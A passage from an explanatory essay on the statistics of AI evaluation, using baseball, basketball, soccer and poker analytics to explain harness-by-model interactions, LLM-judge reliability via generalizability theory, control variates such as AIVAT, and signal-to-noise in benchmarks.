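A single park factor also works only if the park helps all hitters equally. Yankee Stadium's right-field fence is close to home plate, and left-handed hitters tend to hit their long balls to right field, so the park helps them more than right-handers. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (the park) depends on another (the hitter). Analysts account for it by calculating separate park factors for left- and right-handed hitters.

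### Teammates who always play together

Basketball players depend heavily on their teammates. A player's plus-minus is the number of points by which the team outscores its opponents while that player is on the court, so an ordinary player who shares the court with stars looks excellent. Adjusted plus-minus tries to correct for this. The analyst divides every game into stretches without substitutions and fits the equation

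home team's margin = home advantage + ratings of its five players − ratings of the five visitors + chance

with the margin in points per 100 possessions.

Ordinary regression picks the ratings that minimize the total squared error. This works badly when two teammates nearly always play together. Suppose A and B share the court for 4,000 possessions, in which the team outscores its opponents by 6 points per 100. Each also plays 100 possessions without the other. The team wins A's 100 possessions by 10 points and loses B's by 4. If everyone else is average, ratings of +10 for A and −4 for B fit all three results perfectly. But luck typically moves the margin over 100 possessions by about 12 points, so the 14-point gap between the two players has a standard error of about 17. We can tell from the shared possessions that the pair is worth about 6 points per 100, but not how to divide the credit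 between them.

Analysts therefore use regularized regression, which minimizes

total squared error + λ × sum of the squared ratings

so that an extreme rating needs strong evidence. The best λ is the ratio of the chance variance to the variance of true ratings. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, λ is 12²/3², or 16, and the estimates become +2.9 for A and +2.1 for B. This is shrinkage again. The penalty has the same effect as adding 1,600 average possessions to each player's record, much as Tango adds 74 average games to a team's.

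The split is nearly equal because there is little evidence to separate the two players, so it does not show that they are equally good. If A is a star and B is ordinary, the method will underrate A and overrate B for as long as the coach keeps them together. Coaches also choose line-ups based on the score, for example by sending on reserves once a game is decided. A coach who drew line-ups at random would get better data but lose games.

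### Every model in every harness

AI testers can run any model in any harness if they can pay for the computing, but some studies have to rely on existing leaderboard data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the contributor who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variance that affects rankings, more than the model's architecture did. They warn that this isn't simply the contributor's own effect, because it also includes unrecorded differences in training. In an experiment, the tester assigns the harness, so such differences can't be mistaken for the harness's effect.

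Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. These are two of the models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks of which they used 63:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
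| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Each score comes from one run per task. Sida Wang's rule for two similar models gives a lead on 63 tasks a standard error of about 6 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could be luck. The 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI has a standard error of about 9 points and is very unlikely to be luck. A repeat would probably produce a somewhat smaller swing, though, because this one is the largest in the table.

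The run records suggest some reasons why different harnesses suit different models. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a final command that never finished. But GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands in PI. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. This ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept repeating an edit command without its required content. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks.

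Testing each model in its developer's own harness doesn't solve the problem, because models don't always score highest there. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two benchmarks but not on Terminal-Bench 4, and GPT never scored highest with OpenAI's Codex.

### Why a single correction fails

A park factor for harnesses would adjust every model's score by the same amount. In the table, the two models average 53.2% in OpenHands and 45.2% in PI, so PI seems to lower a model's score by 7.9 points. Suppose an evaluator has only the PI scores and adds 7.9 points to predict results in OpenHands. This predicts 38.1% for Claude, which actually scored 57.1%, and 68.3% for GPT, which actually scored 49.2%. The correction reduces the error for Claude from 27 points to 19 but increases the error for GPT from 11 to 19. No single number can correct both, because moving from PI to OpenHands raised Claude's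 score and lowered GPT's.

*SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, found a similar pattern when it ran four models in both Codex and Claude Code, as neither harness was consistently better. *When Agents Fail* (2026) points out that such opposing effects can cancel in an average, so two harnesses with equal average scores may still rank the models differently.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models' compliance with banking rules in different harnesses. The models' average compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% between harnesses. But one of the models, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). A test of whether harness effects differed between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07), so this is weaker evidence than the results on Terminal-Bench 4.

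The size of an interaction also depends on which models the tester includes, because it is a deviation from their average. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash did 4.6 points better in the harness Goose than the averages for the model and the harness predicted. Leaving out one other model, Qwen3.8, reduced the figure to 1.9 points.

### How much the harness matters

The largest comparison found that scores depended more on the model than on the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a shared harness and in its developer's own. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that scores differed by up to 45 percentage points between models and up to 9 between harnesses, a ratio of 5.2 to 1.

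But the models ranged from GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best at the time, and the gap between those two is obvious without a benchmark. Nine points is larger than most gaps between leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a similar difference on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 5.2 ratio also leaves out interactions between models and harnesses, because the analysis assumes each harness has the same effect on every model.

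*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) measured interactions between model and harness by running five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, differences between harnesses for 12%, interactions between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

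Chance inflates the interaction share. With only three runs per pair, some pairs will look well matched through luck, and that alone would produce about half of the 12%. After this correction, their figures give roughly these reliabilities for comparing the five models:

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One run in one harness | 0.65 |
| Five runs in one harness | 0.82 |
| Unlimited runs in one harness | 0.88 |
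| One run in each of five harnesses | 0.90 |

Five runs spread over five harnesses are therefore slightly better than any number of runs in one. Repeating a test in one harness averages out luck but not that harness's advantage for particular models, while using several harnesses averages out both. Reliability would be lower for models closer in ability than these five.

In two of the four kinds of task, the harness mostly affected whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues compared scores on questions that a model had answered in every harness. In eight of ten cases, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. With one model, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. A low score there is weak evidence of how well the model can do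 the calculations.

### Varying five settings at once

The harness is only part of an agent's setup. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five settings on four scientific tasks. In each task, the agent had to decide whether and how to use specialist models that other researchers had trained for that kind of problem. The researchers tested four levels of information, three of reasoning, four of instructions to check the answer, three time limits and three sizes of Qwen3.5 model, which makes 432 combinations (4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3) per task. They ran each combination, which they call a cell, five times, for 8,640 runs in total.

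When researchers test every combination of settings instead of changing one at a time, they can use all the runs to estimate each setting's effect. They can also see whether the effect of one setting depends on another.

Three of the tasks were finding promoters (regions of DNA that switch on genes), estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and predicting how RNA folds. On these tasks, the specialist did better than the language model alone, and the agent's score was the share of the gap between them that it closed. For each setting, the table gives the difference between the best and worst averages, divided by the standard deviation between repeated runs.

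| Setting | Range tested | Promoters | Redshift | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | None to a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 35 to 397 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None to kept throughout | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 5 to 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Checking | No request to a strict rule | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, but the ranking depends on how widely the researchers varied each setting. The full recipe for the redshift task included instructions and sample code for most of the solution. Every completed run with this recipe matched the score the researchers got by running the specialist themselves. Without it, the average agent did worse than guessing the same redshift for every galaxy, and the intermediate levels of information made little difference. If the researchers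 had tested weaker hints or a wider range of models, the choice of model could have had the largest effect.

On the fourth task, 152 astronomy questions, giving agents the full recipe for running the specialist lowered their accuracy from about 71% to 62% instead of raising it. The language model alone could answer 97% of the questions correctly and the specialist only 67%, but agents used the specialist in 99.8% of completed runs and averaged 69%.

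Extra time helped only some agents. Increasing the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes raised the largest model's average score slightly and lowered the smallest model's. Part of the drop comes from weak attempts that finished, and so counted toward the average, only when they had more time. When Wiedmann and colleagues compared only cells with at least three completed runs at every time limit, the drop disappeared. The evidence that more time harms a small model is therefore weak.

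For Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested separately, time had a larger effect than information on every task. The model spent 73% of its running time waiting for code and other tools, so a faster computer would probably help as much as a longer time limit. Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, described earlier, also changed what the model could achieve.

Repeated runs of the same cell often disagreed. In 42% of cells, some runs finished and others ran out of time. Among runs that made a genuine attempt at one of the three tasks, differences between cells accounted for only 46% of the variance. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 requires 4 × 0.54/0.46, or 4.7, runs per cell, which is why the researchers recommend about five. Including all completed runs raises the number required to 6.2.

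Five runs per cell is an average for comparing very different setups. Two setups that differ by a point or two would need far more. The astronomy questions would take 54 genuine attempts per cell, because nearly all the agents relied on the same specialist and so differed little. On the redshift task, the 95% interval for a single cell's average after five runs extended nearly as far on each side as the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist's.

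### Why more questions can't correct a judge's preference

Generalizability theory applies the same idea to any number of sources of variation. For an answer that a judge grades, it writes the score as

score = overall mean + system + item + judge + system×item + system×judge + item×judge + system×item×judge + run

A system here is a model with its instructions. The judge term measures how strict a judge is overall, and the system×judge term measures how much that judge favours a particular system.

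If two systems answer the same items and have the same judges, then an easy item or a strict judge affects both equally and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Only terms that involve the system, and the variation between runs, can distort the comparison. With *I* items, *J* judges and *R* runs, the error variance of a system's average is

σ²(system×item)/*I* + σ²(system×judge)/*J* + σ²(system×item×judge)/(*IJ*) + σ²(run)/(*IJR*)

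Averaging divides the variance of each effect by the number of independent draws of that effect. Each item has its own system×item effect, so averaging over *I* items divides that variance by *I*. But if a judge adds 0.3 points to each of system A's answers because of their style, the average bonus is still 0.3 after 10,000 items. Only a different judge has a new preference, so the system×judge variance is divided by the number of judges, not by *I*.

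In an invented example, the variances are 4 for systems, 30 for system×item, 2 for system×judge and 64 for the last two terms together, and each system runs once on each item. If one judge grades 1,200 items, the error variance is 0.03 + 2 + 0.05, and the reliability is 4/6.08, or 0.66. With the same number of judgments, four judges could each grade the same 300 items. The error variance would then be 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.05, and the reliability 0.86. The same equation applies with harnesses in place of judges, so more runs in one harness can't remove the advantage it gives a particular model.

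A uniformly strict judge can make every system miss a fixed pass mark without changing their ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on the theory, distinguishes relative error, which affects rankings, from absolute error, which also matters when a score has to reach a pass mark.

The tester also has to decide whether the judges are a sample or the whole group of interest. If a company will only use three particular judges, their shared preferences are part of what it wants to measure. In Kishore's simulated example, treating the judges as the whole group raised the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores then describe what those three judges prefer, and another judge might disagree.

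### Nine judges and six

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models with three sets of instructions each. Nine AI judges each graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public sets of open-ended requests, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a fourth set that Anand assembled from items on which systems had received very different scores.

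Anand included three of the nine judges to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge accessed through a different service. The copy behaved almost like the original, so using several services for one model adds very little independence. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel.

The table gives the highest reliability a single judge could achieve with unlimited items, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

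| Items | Limit, nine judges | Judges needed | Limit, six judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

Three of the four sets can reach the usual threshold with a single current judge. Any panel has this limit, but how high it is depends on which judges the tester would accept, and published studies rarely specify that.

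The grading instructions matter too. Anand kept the prompts, systems and judges the same but replaced the general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers. The limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. A tester should therefore improve the instructions before adding judges.

These results may overstate how well benchmarks separate similar systems, since the systems included models from 2024. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets, and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. As in baseball, when differences in skill narrow, chance and judges' preferences account for a larger share of the variance. A single judge would put two neighboring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is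 hardly better than chance, and using three judges barely helped.

Higher reliability also improves accuracy less than expected. On a set of article summaries graded by human experts, moving from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement). Averaging over more judges doesn't remove preferences they all share, such as a liking for long answers.

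### Choosing between two answers

Judges agree much more about systems when they choose between two answers than when they give each a score. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with one fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. Across the 11 systems with complete data, the judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured, and the single-judge limit was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. The limit stayed above 0.95 without the oldest models. Eleven systems is a small sample, but even the lower end of the interval is above every limit for scored answers in the table.

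When a judge sees two answers side by side, their order can affect which one wins. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting 8.6 points for every system would not correct it. The tester can instead show every pair in both orders, so that each system's advantage from coming first cancels its disadvantage from coming second.

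Always putting one system first would overstate its win rate by about 4.3 points compared with using both orders. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7 points. Even with both orders and one very consistent judge, 37 of the 53 improvements were too small to detect reliably with the usual number of items, because each win or loss provides little information.

### Asking the same judge again

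Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common one. The verdict was almost always the same on about half of the questions, but on more than a quarter, over 20% of verdicts were in the minority.

A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, a majority vote of three about 90%, and a majority vote of 11 about 95%. Having the models always choose the most likely next word reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

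Yagubyan calculates that a benchmark of 100 such questions would have about 14 wrong verdicts per run and suggests that this could reverse close rankings. But the errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel in the total score. If they are independent, they would typically change the number of wins by at most 3 or 4, which could still reverse a close ranking.

Repeated voting can't settle disagreements between judges. Even after 50 votes each, the two judge models chose the same answer on only 76% of questions. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

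This is compatible with Anand's finding that judges hardly disagree when they choose between answers, because Yagubyan counts verdicts on single questions, while Anand measures whether a judge favours a system across all of them. If one judge prefers system A's poem and system B's proof, and another prefers the reverse, they disagree on both questions but give the systems equal totals. In the variance equation, such disagreements belong to the system×item×judge term, which shrinks as the tester adds items.

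GPT-4o mini also chose the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But it had written all the A answers itself, so, as Yagubyan acknowledges, it may partly have been favouring its own style. Anand's test is better evidence of an order effect because it swapped the order.

### Wins above replacement and the user's own setup

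Baseball analysts combine many of these corrections in wins above replacement, an estimate of how many more games a team wins with a player than with a substitute it could cheaply call up from the minor leagues. Analysts convert the player's contributions into runs, adjust for the league, ballpark and era, subtract what a substitute would have produced, and count roughly ten runs as one win. If a substitute would have produced 50 runs, the hitter whose 100 runs became 90 after the park adjustment is worth four wins instead of five.

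In *WAC* (2026), short for "wins above Claude", the data analyst Benn Stancil borrows the idea. Stancil and colleagues built a benchmark for data analysis, but found that people cared little about its scores and wanted to know whether a product beat something they had built themselves in two weeks and connected to their own tools. Stancil therefore suggests comparing new products with an easy alternative, such as Claude Code connected to the company's files.

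Stancil also objects to standardized benchmarks in general, because a tool's usefulness often depends on the context of one business, including its documents, habits and unusual problems, and that context is inherently hard to standardize. Companies have learned this about employees, and some now give job candidates a few days of paid work instead of puzzles.

The experiments partly support Stancil. Information was the most important setting for the Qwen models, and changing the harness reversed the order of two leading models. Wins above replacement can work across teams because a hitter does much the same job for all of them, but an AI model may do quite different jobs for two companies. The easy alternative is also less stable than a minor-league substitute, since each new release of Claude Code would lower a competitor's score even if the competitor hadn't changed.

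But a model's average over many setups and its value in one user's setup are different quantities. A public benchmark can estimate the average by testing models in several harnesses and with different amounts of information. Only a trial in the user's own setup can measure how much better or worse than its average the model does there. The objection shows that the average can't replace the trial, but the average is still useful because most buyers can run only a short trial.

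Shrinkage combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points on average over many setups, and the lead in a single setup typically differs from that average by 5 points. A company tries both models on 50 of its own tasks, and B wins by 6. By Sida Wang's rule, this result has a standard error of about 7 points, so the trial gets a weight of 5²/(5² + 7²), or 0.34. The trial result is 10 points below A's average lead, so the best estimate for this company is 4 − 0.34 × 10, which leaves A ahead by 0.6 points. If B had won by the same margin on 200 tasks, the weight would be 0.67 and the estimate would put B ahead by 2.7.

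## Measures less exposed to luck than the final result

A baseball team that wins by one run gets the same credit in the standings as a team that wins by ten. Similarly, a coding agent that fails one of 20 tests usually scores zero, the same as an agent that writes nothing. Final results leave out most of what happened, so analysts look for finer measures that depend less on luck, such as runs, shots or completed steps.

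### Runs instead of wins

The baseball writer Bill James estimated how often a team should win from the runs it scores and allows:

expected winning percentage = (runs scored)²/((runs scored)² + (runs allowed)²)

Analysts call this the Pythagorean expectation because of the squares. The 2002 New York Yankees scored 897 runs and allowed 697. The squares are 804,609 and 485,809, which give an expected winning percentage of .624, or 101 wins in 162 games. The Yankees won 103, two more than expected. An exponent of 1.83 fits baseball a little better than 2. In basketball the best exponent is about 14, because teams that outscore their opponents overall win far more consistently than in baseball.

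The formula typically misses a baseball team's record by about 4 wins, mostly because some teams happen to score more of their runs in close games and others in one-sided ones. Luck of all kinds moves a record by about 6.4 wins, which is a variance of 41. If the formula's misses are pure luck, unrelated to the luck in the run totals, then measuring teams by runs instead of wins removes 16 (4 squared) of that 41 and raises the reliability of a season's results from about 0.66 to 0.76.

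To test this, an analyst can calculate both measures from the first half of a season and see which better predicts wins in the second half. Baseball analysts generally find that runs scored and allowed predict slightly better than wins do. The 2016 Texas Rangers, for example, won 95 games when the formula predicted 82 from their runs, and the next year they won 78. But some of the differences between actual and predicted wins reflect skill, since a team with excellent relief pitchers can win more games than the formula predicts by winning more of the close ones.

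### Which great teams were lucky

Run totals contain luck too. Birnbaum (2005), in *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?*, tried to remove it by comparing each player's season with the two before and the two after, giving the nearest seasons double weight and shrinking the average towards the league's. Birnbaum counted the difference as luck and added three kinds of lucky timing. This is the calculation for the 1993 Philadelphia Phillies, who won 97 games and the National League pennant:

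| Source of luck | Runs gained |
|---|---|
| Hitters did better than in surrounding seasons | +131 |
| Pitchers did better than in surrounding seasons | +39 |
| The team scored more than its hits and walks implied | +24 |
| Opponents scored more than their hits and walks implied | −1 |
| The team won fewer games than its runs implied | −31 |
| Total | +162 |

If ten runs equal one win, luck gave the Phillies 16 extra wins, and they had the talent of an 81–81 team. By the same method, the 2001 Seattle Mariners, who won 116 games, had the talent to win 89.

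Birnbaum points out that the Phillies finished last in their division in 1992 and second-last in 1994. This is weak confirmation, because the estimate used the players' results from those years. For the same reason, the method can't forecast a season. To test it, an analyst would have to estimate talent from earlier seasons only, then check whether that estimate predicted the next season's record better than the previous season's record did.

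The method probably also counts some real changes in skill as luck. It rates Norm Cash's 1961 season as one of the luckiest ever, although Cash used an illegal corked bat. Across all teams, Birnbaum's estimates of luck have a standard deviation of 7.2 wins, more than the 6.4 that chance should produce if players' skill stayed constant.

### Expected goals

Goals are so rare in soccer that analysts often count chances instead. They use thousands of earlier shots from similar distances and angles to estimate the probability that an average player would score from each shot. They may also consider whether the shot was a header and where the defenders stood. A team's expected goals are the sum of these probabilities. If a team takes a penalty, worth about 0.78, and eight shots worth 0.06 each, it has 1.26 expected goals even if it scores none. Luck in finishing would typically move its actual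 total about 0.8 goals above or below that.

The test is again whether the measure predicts later results. After a few matches, expected goals generally predict a team's future goals better than its past goals do. This advantage shrinks over the season, because luck in finishing averages out but errors in the shot probabilities do not. Expected goals also underrate an exceptional finisher such as Lionel Messi, who for years scored more than an average player would have from the same shots.

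### Subtracting luck that averages zero

If an analyst knows the exact probabilities behind a piece of luck, it is possible to remove that luck without underrating anyone. Suppose *X* is a player's result and *W* is a measure of luck, such as the strength of the cards, whose average is known. The corrected result is

*X* − *c*(*W* − average of *W*)

The term in brackets averages zero, so the subtraction doesn't change anyone's expected score, whatever the fixed number *c* is. The best choice of *c* reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *W*. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance, so a tester needs only about a tenth as many games for the same precision. Statisticians call *W* a control variate.

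*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) applied this to poker. A poker result depends on the cards and on the players' random choices, since good players bluff unpredictably. If one player is a program, the tester knows the probabilities of its choices and can correct for the luck in them as well as in the cards.

Suppose the program folds a quarter of the time in some position and calls otherwise. The tester estimates that the program's opponent gains 8 chips on average after a fold and loses 4 after a call, for an overall average of −1. If the program folds, the opponent was 9 chips luckier than average, so the tester subtracts 9 from the opponent's result. If the program calls, the tester adds 3. These corrections average zero, because 9 × ¼ = 3 × ¾. They would still average zero if the estimate of 8 chips were badly wrong, though they would remove less luck.

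AIVAT makes such a correction for every deal of the cards and every choice by a player whose strategy is known. It also averages the result over all the hidden cards that player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 69%, from 26.0 chips per hand to 8.1, which cut the variance by about 90%. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%. In a much smaller poker game, with a nearly perfect estimate of each position's value, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8%.

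The guarantee fails if the tester chooses the value estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed this using 10,000 hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By tuning the estimates to minimize the variance, they made all 14 players appear to win by huge margins, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They could also make any player a statistically significant winner or loser. The tester therefore has to fix the estimates in advance. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, let the estimates improve during a match, but correct each hand using only data from earlier hands.

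### Poker between language models

Some recent poker tests of language models use AIVAT. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each model play 5,000 hands against a strong poker program whose strategy they knew. These are five of the results, in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per 100 hands:

| Model | Raw result | After AIVAT | Standard error after AIVAT |
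|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

In the raw results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have beaten the program, but GPT-5.4's lead disappears after the correction for luck. Averaging over the cards the program could have held lowers GPT-5.4's result from +29.1 to +5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for cards that favored GPT-5.4 and 13.8 for choices by the program that favored it leaves −17.8. After the correction, the two GPT models are less than 2 points apart, so the test can't show which is better.

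*PokerSkill* (2026) also uses AIVAT and reports that it reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about 30. Li and colleagues found a median factor of 54 over 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents. The factor depends on the players and on how accurate the value estimates are.

Kaggle's *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses duplicate deals instead. Each pair of its ten models played 20,000 hands, with every sequence of cards dealt twice and the players' seats swapped the second time. This is the poker equivalent of giving two models the same questions. It cancels some of the luck of the deal, but the two hands diverge as soon as the players act differently. AIVAT's correction for players' choices would be hard to apply here, because nobody knows the exact probabilities with which a language model chooses its actions.

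GPT-5.2 won that contest with 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval of about ±7 after 180,000 hands. Provost and colleagues achieved similar precision for GPT-5.4 with 5,000 hands, although the opponents and stakes differed. Softmax also uses duplicate deals in its poker environment for language models.

An earlier contest, PokerBattle.ai, had nine models and only 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues know of no language-model poker benchmark before theirs that used duplicate deals. With the standard deviation that Burch and colleagues measured, luck would typically move an uncorrected result over 3,799 hands by about 21 big blinds per 100 hands. The swings in PokerBattle.ai could be much larger, because each model started with 5,000 big blinds, 50 times as many as in Burch and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's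 o3 finished first, but this is weak evidence that it was the best player.

### The same subtraction in ordinary evaluations

On most benchmarks, a model's score depends partly on luck in which questions the tester picks. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses cheap AI judgments to correct for this luck in evaluations that rely on expensive human judgments.

Suppose people compare two models on 200 prompts and prefer the first 55% of the time. An AI judge prefers the first model on 62% of those prompts but on only 58% of 10,000 similar ones. By the judge's standards, the 200 prompts were 4 points too favorable to the first model. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with people's and vary about as much, the best value of *c* is about 0.5. The corrected estimate is then 55 − 0.5 × 4, or 53%, and its variance is about 25% lower than the uncorrected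 estimate's.

If the judge tends to rate long answers higher, that bias raises both the 62% and the 58%, so it mostly cancels out. Replacing the human votes with the judge's would build the bias into the score. The correction requires that the 200 prompts be a random sample of the same kind of prompts as the 10,000. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) applies control variates to mathematics tests, using additional signals from language models that the tester can sample as often as needed.

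Expected goals and run totals have no such guarantee, because a great finisher scores more goals than expected on average. These measures are substitutes for the result, and analysts should use them only if they predict later results better than past results do. Most of the finer measures in AI evaluation are also substitutes.

### Signal and noise in benchmarks

AI developers often train small models on different datasets and use the data that worked best for a large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks are good guides for such decisions, using 30 benchmarks and 375 models whose weights are public. For models trained with similar computing power, they defined

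signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints/their mean score

A model's benchmark score rises and falls a little between checkpoints, the copies saved during training, even when the model is hardly improving. This variation is the benchmark's noise, and its signal is how widely it spreads the scores of different models. In one test, researchers checked how often pairs of small models trained on different datasets ranked in the same order as billion-parameter models trained on those same datasets. Signal or noise alone barely predicted this agreement, but the ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

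They then tried three ways to improve the ratio. The most effective was to replace the share of correct answers with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. A lower value is better. A small model may solve almost no mathematics problems, yet assign the correct solutions a higher probability than another small model does. The table compares the usual score with bits per byte. The last two columns show the error in predicting a larger model's score from those of smaller models.

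| Benchmark | Signal/noise, usual | Signal/noise, bits per byte | Same order, usual | Same order, bits per byte | Error, usual | Error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 82% | 83% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
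| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% | 2.3% | 0.4% |

With bits per byte, agreement between small and large models on the order of the datasets improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and the prediction error fell on 73%. But Heineman and colleagues define agreement using the same measure for both models, so the result shows that datasets rank consistently by bits per byte at both sizes. It doesn't show that a small model's bits per byte predicts how many problems a large model will solve.

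Their second method was to drop noisy subtasks. A set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full set of 57, and agreement rose by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suspect that low ratios indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark covers, so a more reliable score may be less relevant to the user.

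The third method was to average the scores of several checkpoints. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging helps a developer compare training methods, but a customer uses only one released checkpoint and is affected if it happens to be slightly worse than its neighbors.

### Partial credit for agents

Many agent benchmarks give no credit for incomplete work. Among those in *When Agents Fail*, SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench 2, LOCA-Bench and VitaBench give none, while ClawMark gives partial credit. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests agents on hacking exercises and gives points for steps such as finding a password, because agents often make progress without finishing.

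When some runs earn partial scores between 0 and 1, the scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average *p*, whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*). But the differences between models may also shrink, so lower variance doesn't guarantee higher reliability.

The score also depends on how the tester divides the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports complete success alongside three partial scores for web agents. If a task has four stages of five steps each and an agent gets one step wrong, the agent scores 0% for complete success, 75% for completed stages and 95% if each stage earns credit for its correct steps.

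The choice of weights can even give the less useful agent a higher score. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) tests agents that repair faults in server software. It gives 20% of the credit for detecting a fault and 30% for diagnosing it. A near miss earns about a third of the diagnosis credit. An agent that correctly diagnosed every fault but repaired none could score 50%. An agent that handled 45% of the faults perfectly and missed the rest would score 45%, although a company that needs its servers repaired would prefer the second agent.

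Probabilities can mislead in the same way. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 45% on every two-option question, and another gives it 90% on half the questions and 5% on the rest. If both choose the more probable option, the first gets every question wrong and the second gets half of them right. Yet the first has the lower, and therefore better, average log loss (1.15 bits against 2.24), because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

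### When a substitute predicts better

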